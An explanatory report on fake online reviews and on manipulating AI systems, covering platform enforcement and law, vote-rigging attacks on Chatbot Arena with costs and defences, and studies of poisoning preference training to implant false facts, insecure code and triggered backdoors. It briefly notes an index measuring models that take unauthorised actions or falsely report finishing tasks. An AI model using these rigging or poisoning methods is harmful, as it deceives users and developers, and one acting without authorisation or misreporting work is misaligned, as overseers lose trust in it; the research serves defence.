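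Yelp removed about 11% of the 22 million reviews it received in 2025. Tripadvisor publishes figures every two years. The trade newsletter 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025) reports that Tripadvisor removed 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, out of what must have been about 31 million.

| Platform | Reviews removed or blocked | Share of submissions | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
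| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million | 11% | Reviews judged fake |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 2.4 million | 11% | Reviews removed by staff or along with a closed account |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million | About 9% | Reviews judged fraudulent |
| Google Maps, 2025 | 292 million | About 23% | Reviews that broke any rule |
| Amazon, 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | Not given | Suspected fakes blocked before they appeared |

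All five companies benefit from looking vigilant. Trustpilot also earns its money by selling subscriptions to businesses, and had 27,362 paying customers at the end of 2025. Amazon takes a commission on sales that fake reviews help bring in.

### Why a higher count can mean several things

The number of reviews Trustpilot removed rose by 73% in a year. Growth in submissions explains only part of the increase. If the share removed had stayed at 7.4%, the company would have removed about 5.2 million reviews in 2025. The rest could come from more fraud, better detection or a wider definition of "fake". Each hypothetical explanation in the table below matches the published counts exactly, assuming that every removal was correct.

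| Explanation | Fakes submitted, 2024 and 2025 | Share caught, 2024 and 2025 | Fakes missed, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fraud | 6.0 million, 10.4 million | 75%, 75% | 1.5 million, 2.6 million |
| Better detection | 10 million, 10 million | 45%, 78% | 5.5 million, 2.2 million |
| Wider definition | 6.0 million, 6.0 million, plus 3.3 million reviews of a kind not counted before | 75%, 75% | 1.5 million, 1.5 million |

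Trustpilot has given two of these explanations. It credited better systems for a 53% rise in automatic removals in 2024, and it mentioned "increased fake review volume" in its results for 2025. Both could be true, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

A single scam can substantially change a platform's removal total. Yelp removed 3% of reviews in 2024 and 11% in 2025, when it also closed over 1.3 million accounts, mainly because of scammers posing as airline phone support. Closing an account removes its reviews, so the higher percentage does not necessarily mean a similar increase in review fraud. By contrast, Yelp closed nearly 2,000 accounts in the United States and Canada for trading reviews or similar suspicious activity.

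Counts of blocked reviews can also rise because attackers try again. Suppose a site with a phone check blocks 90% of fakes, and a seller who wants 40 reviews keeps submitting from new accounts until 40 get through. This takes 400 attempts on average, so the site can report 360 blocked fakes even though the seller got all 40 reviews. At 12 cents per phone code and $1 per handwritten review, the 400 attempts cost $448. With generated text, they cost about $48. Cheap text could therefore increase the number of blocked reviews even if no more sellers cheat.

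Software removed 91% of the fake reviews that Trustpilot took down. That figure would be the same if Trustpilot had missed another 20 million fakes, so it doesn't measure the share of all fake reviews that software catches. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) misstates it by describing automated systems "catching more than 90 percent of the fake feedback".

Some platforms also hide reviews without calling them fake. In 2025, Yelp's software declined to recommend 17% of reviews, on top of the 11% removed. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that the software disproportionately hid reviews by users who had fewer friends and had written fewer reviews. New accounts may be more likely to be fake, but some belong to honest customers writing their first review.

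### Counts of AI-written reviews

Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, about 2% of those it received. Tripadvisor (2025) reports removing 214,000 in 2024, or about 0.7%. The percentages could differ because of the year, the sites' users or their detectors. Neither company gives its detector's error rates alongside these counts.

Tripadvisor and Trustpilot both ban AI-written reviews, even from real customers, so their counts of removed AI reviews are not counts of fakes. Tripadvisor told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from ordinary travellers using AI to improve their writing. It removes them anyway to avoid "a sea of sameness". Trustpilot has warned that "bad actors" are using AI to expand their operations. Both statements can be true, since a few dishonest users could produce many fakes while most people who use AI are honest, but outsiders can't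 check the evidence behind either one.

Even an accurate count would not show how many fakes AI had added, because some sellers would have hired a person if they had not had a chatbot.

### Reviews for an invented business

Around 2022, before Britain banned fake reviews, the consumer group Which? tested three platforms by setting up a fictitious company, Gold Lion Labs, and buying it five-star reviews. Walsh describes the results in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*. Which? found its broker through a Google search. Reviews cost as little as £4, and the broker claimed to have supplied nearly 16,000 of them to 570 customers.

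On Facebook, 11 reviews appeared in a single day. Which? reported 29 fake reviewer profiles, and Facebook initially removed 18. It removed the rest after further pressure, more than a month after Which? first reported its findings. The page for the invented business was still live when Walsh wrote the article.

The broker added 19 reviews to Google within a week. After Which? bought Google reviews in a similar test a year earlier, Google said its software scanned every review before publication.

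Trustpilot was slower to infiltrate, but after three weeks Gold Lion Labs had 19 five-star reviews and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. Two accounts had posted the same review in French, saying that the company and its reviews were fake. Trustpilot responded by removing suspected fakes from businesses linked to the investigation and restricting two of those businesses. It also sent the broker a legal demand, and the broker then stopped selling Trustpilot reviews.

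Nineteen profiles that reviewed Gold Lion Labs on Facebook had also reviewed 168 other businesses between them. Researchers at Which? found this from public pages, so Facebook could have found it much more easily from its own records. He and colleagues used the same kind of evidence, links through shared reviewers, to detect sellers on Amazon.

Facebook also failed to remove fake reviews of a real business. A sole trader received 11 fake negative reviews across two dates, and his rating fell from five stars to less than three. If these were all one-star reviews and Facebook used a plain average, he must have had fewer than 11 reviews before the attack. His customers reported the fakes, but Facebook told them that the reviews didn't break its rules. The reviews were still up a month after Which? raised the case.

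The test shows that a buyer with little money and no special knowledge could get fake reviews onto all three platforms. It does not show what share of fakes the platforms caught, because Walsh reports how many reviews appeared but not how many the broker tried to post. Which? also had reasons to publicise failures, because it was campaigning for the stronger law that the article calls for.

Which?'s *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push world's best hotels up the rankings* (2019) looked for suspicious patterns in existing reviews instead of buying reviews to test the site. Tripadvisor said the analysis relied on "too many assumptions", but shortly after Which? contacted it about the site's "best hotel in Jordan", it removed 730 of the hotel's five-star reviews. Patterns alone can be misleading, but the removals suggest that Which? was right about many of these reviews.

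### The Canadian report and estimates of how many reviews are fake

The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project's October 2026 report blames the platforms' enforcement more than their rules. Osborne notes that the platforms already ban fake reviews but enforce the ban incompletely, while brokers get better at avoiding detection. The report describes cheap products sold on Amazon by overseas sellers, and Canadian professional practices that have reportedly paid for Google reviews. Honest sellers have little recourse when competitors buy reviews, so they are tempted to do the same.

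Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company. Osborne wants new federal anti-fraud legislation that would require review sites to detect and report fakes, warn shoppers and rank cheating sellers lower in search results. Social media companies would have to block searches for review-trading groups and check their advertisers more carefully. The Project campaigns against corporate concentration, so it has an interest in finding fault with large platforms.

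Osborne also argues that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews, although a warning did reduce the harm in Akesson and colleagues' mock shop.

Official bodies have weak estimates of how common fake reviews are. In a March 2026 press release, *Fake and misleading reviews*, the CMA cites Truth Engine for the claim that "up to 50% of online reviews are fake". The regulator did not measure this itself and gives no method, and "up to" would allow almost any lower number.

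The share of fake reviews that Trustpilot catches depends heavily on the estimate of how many are fake. Trustpilot received 70 million reviews in 2025 and removed 7.8 million. If 50% of the reviews were fake, it caught at most 22% of the fakes. If 14% were fake, as The Transparency Company estimated for home, legal and medical services, it caught at most 80%.

The CMA's advice to shoppers is also doubtful. The agency suggests that they trust their instincts and be wary of reviews that seem "a bit too slick", but participants in Meng and colleagues' experiment could barely tell generated reviews from real ones.

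### What the American and British laws prohibit

The FTC's rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and Revision Legal's *FTC clamps down on false and misleading customer reviews* confirms that this includes AI-generated ones. Businesses also may not:

- offer rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative
- post reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the business
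- run review sites that falsely appear independent
- suppress reviews through threats, or publish a selection and pretend it is complete
- buy or sell fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity.

Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations of the FTC's consumer review rule. The maximum was $53,088 per violation by August 2026, according to KJK's *FTC consumer review rule enforcement* (2026). The rule does not make a platform liable for fake reviews merely because it hosts them.

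Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act places more responsibility on platforms. Since April 2025 it has banned fake reviews and paid reviews that don't clearly disclose the payment. Anyone who publishes reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove such reviews. This duty applies to an ordinary shop with reviews on its website as well as to Trustpilot or Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can find that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court.

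British law and the FTC's rule treat some paid reviews differently. Suppose a seller gives customers a free kettle for any review, good or bad, and the reviews don't mention the gift. Britain bans this. The part of the FTC's rule on paid reviews covers only rewards that depend on the opinion expressed, so the seller would not break it, although separate FTC guidance calls for disclosing the gift.

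Neither law depends on whether AI wrote the text, so an honest customer can use a chatbot without breaking either of them.

### Cases and penalties in 2025 and 2026

American enforcement began slowly. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the agency had by then alleged a violation of its rule on reviews and testimonials in only one case, against Growth Cave. That case mainly concerned false claims about earnings, but the FTC also alleged that the company used testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it.

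The same month, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The 2024 order had banned Rytr from offering any tool for generating reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce false ones. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC updates December 22-26, 2025* (2026) reports that the agency decided the original complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision moved attention away from companies that supply writing tools and towards businesses that use fake reviews, which remain illegal.

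A larger case followed in April 2026. According to the FTC, employees of TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller, posed as customers to write several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. The company also allegedly offered customers discounts for five-star reviews and paid a vendor for automated social media profiles that posted more fakes. *FTC Takes TruHeight’s Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs*, an article from an advertising watchdog, attributes some of the fabricated reviews to AI chatbots.

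The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment but suspends part of it once the company and its owners pay $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, the payment works out to $250 per review, far below the maximum penalty. The share for the reviews alone is even lower, because the order also settles the claims about children's height.

In May 2026, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service after a referral from the FTC. They allege that the company created more than 15,000 fictitious business profiles on Google, gave them fake five-star reviews and used them to attract people who needed home repairs, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. They are seeking civil penalties and compensation for consumers.

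National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) calls such cases "the tip of a potential iceberg", though lawyers who advise businesses on compliance have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. Platform penalties are much more common. In 2025, Yelp placed 491 alerts on business pages over paid or suspicious reviews.

British regulators started with agreements and advice. Google signed undertakings in January 2025 to improve its detection of fake reviews and penalise businesses that benefit from them, and Amazon gave its own later that year. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* notes that both came from investigations under the older law. The CMA also checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent 54 of them advisory letters. It reports that 90% made changes, but this doesn't show whether shoppers saw fewer fake reviews.

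The first formal cases about fake reviews under the new Act came in March 2026. The CMA opened investigations into five companies, and stressed that it had not yet reached any conclusions:

- **Autotrader and Feefo:** whether one-star reviews that Feefo moderated were missing from Autotrader's site and ratings.
- **Dignity:** whether the funeral company asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria.
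- **Just Eat:** whether its rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers.
- **Pasta Evangelists:** whether it offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews.

None of these investigations centres on networks of synthetic accounts or on generated text. Known companies are easier to bring a case against than anonymous brokers abroad, so the cases brought are a poor guide to which kind of manipulation is most common.

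Review platforms can face penalties too. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, according to Business Quarter. The fine is roughly 2% of Trustpilot's 2025 revenue. The company disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

### How to test whether removal has kept pace

Trustpilot responds to concerns about AI by saying that its own AI has also improved. The company's release on its 2024 figures adds that a growing collection of reviews gives it more data for finding fraud. Automatic removals rose from about 4.1 million in 2024 to 7.1 million in 2025, while other removals rose from about 450,000 to 700,000, so software made about 90% of removals in both years. These figures don't show whether the software kept up with the people posting fake reviews, because that depends on how many fakes remained.

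An independent auditor could estimate the share of fake reviews a platform catches by repeating the Which? test on a larger scale and recording every attempt. Suppose the auditor arranges 400 fake reviews of invented businesses, and the platform blocks or removes 240 within three months. The catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If these fakes were typical and all the platform's removals were correct, 7.8 million removals would imply 13 million fakes, of which 5.2 million got through.

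The auditor would then repeat the test each year. If removals rose to 10 million but the catch rate fell to 50%, the number of fakes getting through would nearly double to 10 million, even though the platform could report record removals.

The 400 reviews would have to include handwritten and generated text, new and old accounts, and both refunded purchases and reviews from brokers, because a platform might catch one kind and miss another. For refunded purchases, researchers could instead watch the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, as He and colleagues did, and check how many of the resulting reviews stay up.

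The auditor should also record how long each fake review stays up, since one that lasts a month can generate many sales before it disappears. The test should include a sample of reviews from confirmed customers, some of whom used AI to write them, because a platform could otherwise raise its catch rate by deleting more reviews of every kind.

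## Simulated vote attacks on AI leaderboards

Vote manipulation on leaderboards is easier to study than fake reviews. To measure how many fake reviews a platform misses, someone has to post fakes on the live site. Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting leaderboard, has released records of about 1.7 million votes, so researchers can add dishonest votes to a copy and recalculate the ranking without misleading anyone. The leaderboard began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a company called Arena now runs it.

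### How votes become a ranking

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every AI model a score. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))/400))

If A scores 1,300 and B scores 1,200, A should win 64% of their contests. A lead of 10 points means a 51.4% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Reward models use the same curve on a different scale.

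The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A wins 64 of 100 contests against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, then A is about 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

As with star averages, the number of fake votes needed to raise a model's rating grows with the number of honest ones. A model that wins half its contests against equally rated opponents can gain 10 points with extra wins equal to about 3% of its existing votes, which is 59 wins if it has 2,000 votes and 593 if it has 20,000.

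### Voting only when the target appears

Visitors don't see the models' names until they have voted, which is meant to stop them from favouring one company. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this protection is weak. For most of the 22 models they studied, they could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a chosen model had written an answer. An attacker could therefore vote only when that model appeared.

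Some of the researchers, who run Chatbot Arena, supplied an offline simulation based on votes from about 477,000 users. The team added an attacker's votes and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions. An interaction is any contest the attacker starts, whether or not they vote.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
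| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second, by voting against it | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model in second place already had 20,071 votes, so the attacker needed only 3.5% more. But the attacker had to go through about 65 contests for each vote, because each contest involved only two of the simulated leaderboard's 129 models.

These vote counts are probably too low. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker would mistake 5% of other models' answers for the target's. Over 45,000 interactions, that would produce about 4,300 contests with a false match, roughly six times the 696 votes in the table. The reported counts match the number of times the target should have appeared, so they seem to exclude these mistakes. Votes based on false matches would spread over many models and might not change the result much, but they would give the site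 more suspicious activity to find.

### What an attack would cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

total cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of learning to recognise the target

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. If the site has no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the main cost is learning to recognise the target, an estimated $440 at most.

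The gap between votes and interactions matters because a site can limit or charge for either. The table applies the formula to the move from second place to first. It assumes that each account is limited to 100 actions and costs either $5 or 10 cents, which is about the price of a phone verification code on many platforms.

| Defence | Cost if it applies to votes | Cost if it applies to interactions |
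|---|---|---|
| Limit per account, accounts at 10 cents | $0.70 | $45 |
| Limit per account, accounts at $5 | $35 | $2,250 |
| A new question required each time | $1,531 | $99,000 |

The account costs are added to the $440, while the figure in the last row replaces it. Counting interactions makes each defence about 65 times as expensive to get past, but a limit still adds little to the cost if accounts are 10 cents each.

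The last row uses the researchers' estimate that preparing to recognise the target's answer to a new question costs about $2.20. That estimate may be far too high, because an attacker may not need to prepare for each new question. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested their own recognition method on answers from the real site. It correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30 answers from each of three models, even with questions it had not been trained on.

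Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users when Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with it in August 2024. By the time they published in January 2025, it was adding logins and further tests to block bots. But people may ask different questions when they log in, because they are no longer anonymous.

The researchers also designed a test that compares each user's votes with what the scores predict. It catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those contests. The site could catch the second attacker by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for users whose votes follow the alterations. Larger alterations make this attacker easier to catch but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

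Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hired many real people to vote. A company promoting its own model would also recognise that model's answers more easily than an outsider would.

Chatbot Arena's developers said in the paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have manipulated it with automated votes to win bets on which company would rank first. The claim remains unverified, and the operators replied that their defences would defeat such an attack.

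### Votes on other models' contests

Min and colleagues found a more efficient attack. Because every score depends on the others, a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

Suppose an attacker wants to move a target model above a rival. The rival is 100 points above a model called Cedar because it won 64 of their 100 contests. Cedar and another model, Dune, have equal scores because each won 50 of their 100 contests. The target is 50 points above Dune, so it is 50 points behind the rival. The attacker adds 39 votes for Dune against Cedar, which raises Dune's share of wins to 64% and puts Cedar 100 points below it. The rival's score falls with Cedar's because it is based on the rival's wins against Cedar. The target is now 50 points ahead of the rival, although nobody has cast a new vote on either of them.

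The effect is much weaker on a real leaderboard, where each model has faced many others, but the attacker can use nearly every contest instead of one in 65. Min and colleagues simulated 20,000 new votes on top of Chatbot Arena's historical records. They count every contest as a vote, so their votes correspond to Huang, Nasr and colleagues' interactions. An attacker who influenced only the target's own contests raised it by 4 places on average, while one who used every contest raised it by about 10. The second attacker still raised the target by 5 or 6 places when it never appeared in the new contests.

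These gains are for models that started around 92nd on average, so they don't show that 20,000 votes could lift a model from 11th place to first. The main result also assumes that the attacker knows which models are competing in every contest. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the contests, the gain fell to between 4 and 6 places. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to recognise the answers, the target rose by an average of 3 to 5 places, depending on how much voting data the attacker had. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

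Min and colleagues also tried several defences:

- Temporarily discarding votes from anyone who repeats the same choice 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simple attack, in which the attacker abstains whenever the target is absent.
- Checking for unusual voting patterns caught one version of the stronger attack. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
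- Discarding a vote whenever the losing model had been more than 70% likely to win still left the attacker with a gain of 6 or 7 places.

The last defence would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If a model has a 75% chance of winning, its opponent should still win a quarter of their contests. A site that discards those results would make strong models look stronger than they are.

### When two votes decide first place

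Some rankings are so close that a few honest votes decide them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places.

In both votes, the second-ranked model lost to a much lower-ranked one, 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets change scores more than expected results do, because a vote moves a score in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model is 95% likely to win, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win would raise it.

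Removing a few votes also changed the leader on other AI leaderboards. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes was enough in a ranking for questions about images, and 18 of 10,501 in one for building websites. The same problem occurs outside AI, as in a ranking of basketball teams where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leader.

MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions, was much sturdier. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this. However, MT-bench compared only six models, and wide gaps between models also make a ranking sturdier.

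An attacker can't delete other people's votes, and the researchers had full knowledge of the data when they picked the most influential ones to remove. The result is therefore little evidence of how hard an attack would be. It does show that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, and that first place doesn't prove a model is better. Careless voting adds to the uncertainty. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

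### Gaining rank within the rules

A company can also improve its position without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before a release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish every score, so they could pick the version that did best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

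Picking the best score from several versions of a model gives an advantage even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

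LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not show a real difference. That is correct, but a company allowed to choose between the scores would still publish the higher one, 1,069.

The two sides disagree more about how large the advantage can be. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The operators objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

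A rough calculation supports the operators on the part of a score's inflation that is due to luck. If 50 identical models each received 3,000 votes, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct this.

New votes would not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. If one version is chattier and voters like that, its high score will last. The operators think this helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies end up with models that suit the leaderboard's voters but are no better at anything else.

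Meta's Llama 4 entry could mislead people because it was not the version Meta released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the public version to the site, published more than 2,000 of the original entry's contests and said they would tighten their rules. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, they stressed that they published scores only for models that companies released. Willison objected that this did not address the main complaint, that companies could test dozens of versions and release only the winner.

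Singh and colleagues also found that large companies' models appeared in far more contests. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of them, compared with up to 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The operators say they show the best models more often to improve users' experience. Frequent appearances give a company more questions and votes that it could use for training. They also help an outside attacker, because 696 votes would take only about 2,050 interactions, instead of 45,000, for a model in 34% of contests.

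The two sides also gave different figures for open models' share of the data, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues put the share at about 9%, counting only fully open-source models. The operators rejected that figure and gave 40.9%. Adding Singh and colleagues' 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences or undisclosed training data brings their total to nearly 39%.

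Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every test score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The operators promised only to state openly that any company could test several versions and, if a company had tested more than ten at once, to mark its released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

### The leaderboard in 2026

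According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before its release. Readers can now see that a score may change, but the tag doesn't show how many other versions the company tried.

Arena has also strengthened its filters. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes can come from the same heavily repeated question, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently. The January change barely affected the rankings. The data may have contained little manipulation, or the filters may have missed it, since Min and colleagues' attacker could escape a similar check by making some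 votes look normal.

Another change may make attacks harder by bringing in more honest votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of chats with a single model into contests between two, and it has counted those votes since May. Arena had to correct these votes for two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

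Arena no longer relies only on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. An attacker would have to stage working sessions to influence these scores, which takes more effort than voting for an answer. The simulations by Min and colleagues and by Huang, Nasr and colleagues covered only votes.

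AI companies still take part in large numbers. In September and October 2026, Arena added new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and many others, often several in a week. Many AI companies also pay for its research. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Arena sells AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. Arena's sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October.

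These figures reflect demand for Arena's data, but they do not measure how much a high rank influences which models companies release or customers choose. Popularity with users does not guarantee demand for the data. Yupp, a rival that let people compare models for free and sold the results to AI companies, attracted more than 1.3 million users but closed in March 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

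Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, yet it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Outsiders can check its calculations when it releases votes, as Huang, Shen and colleagues did, but they can't easily check which votes its filters removed or whether the people who cast the rest were honest.

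## Training experiments with dishonest user feedback

Training a model on dishonest votes changes the model itself, not just its score on a leaderboard. Developers keep the feedback they train on private, so researchers deliberately corrupt the training data of small public models and compare the results with copies trained on honest feedback.

### From a false vote to a changed answer

In RLHF, false preferences affect the language model through the reward model, where the distortion can be hard to detect. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied training software that secretly swaps the preferred and rejected answers in comparisons involving hate speech. Swapping all of these comparisons lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Even reward models trained on unaltered data matched the recorded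 preferences about two-thirds of the time, so a drop of a few points could be mistaken for noise.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of the methods that do without a reward model. It predicts people's choices from how far training has already moved the language model:

predicted chance that people prefer B to A = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*s*(B) − *s*(A))))

Here *s*(B) is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model now gives answer B to the probability it gave B before this training. *s*(A) is the same for answer A. The developer chooses *β*, which sets how much a given change in the model counts.

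Suppose a model gives the true answer A 99% of the time and the false answer B 1% of the time. Before training, both scores are zero, so the predicted chance that a user prefers B is 50%. A user then votes for B. If training raises B to 10% and lowers A to 90%, the predicted chance rises to 92% with *β* at 1. The formula now fits the vote better, but the model gives the false answer ten times as often.

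Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on each answer. It makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to the model's overall drift from its starting point. This suits chatbot companies because most users see one answer at a time.

### What an ordinary user's votes can do

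Most experiments give the attacker more power than a chatbot user has, such as the ability to write the answers in the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only send prompts and vote on the replies. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, then upvotes those replies. According to Entezami and Naseh, an earlier study also treated ordinary users as attackers, but Hillel's team tested whether votes could change what a model presents as fact.

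In the main experiments, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr, a public model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 simulated the attacker's votes and the other 1,800 came from an ordinary preference dataset. One of the falsehoods was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The researchers checked the results on a Qwen model of the same size.

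The researchers first measured an upper limit by letting the attacker write training examples directly, which ordinary users cannot do. The model then chose the false fact in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions.

The table shows the results for an attacker limited to prompts and votes, with the same 2,000 examples.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice questions | Given in answers to open questions |
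|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim about the animal from 5% to 51%. Each question had only two options, so guessing would give 50%. The model no longer favoured the true claim, but the result doesn't clearly show that it had learned the false one. The financial result was higher, but it also started higher, at 34%, because small models often make things up when asked about the markets.

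The open-ended questions are closer to how people use a chatbot, and the false facts mostly did not appear in the answers, even when the researchers raised the attacker's share to 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can shift a model between habits it already has more easily than they can teach it something that contradicts what it has already learned.

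The model's score on a condensed general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would notice nothing. With direct access, for example, the score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The effect was much weaker with DPO. The paper reports 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open questions, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO's, but both figures are far below 51%. The results support the narrower conclusion that an ordinary user's votes have some effect under both methods.

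The team also tried the prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time. This shows only that a leading model followed the user's instructions, because the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the votes and don't know whether OpenAI would have used them.

### Attackers who can rewrite the training data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 public models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, against a stronger attacker who could edit 3% to 5% of the preference pairs, including the answers. The attacker aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger.

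One set of tests used a trigger meant to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. Averaged across the four topics, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. Larger models were not consistently safer. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest and 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters, while the larger of two Yi models was slightly more resistant than the smaller. Results also varied by topic within a single model. When triggered, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 mentioned Trump almost every time but hardly ever mentioned Tesla. A test of one model on one topic therefore may not predict the results for other models or topics.

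In a second set, the trigger was supposed to make answers worse. Helpfulness fell sharply in every model, by 21 to 58 points on an automatic scorer's scale, while honesty fell by no more than 12.

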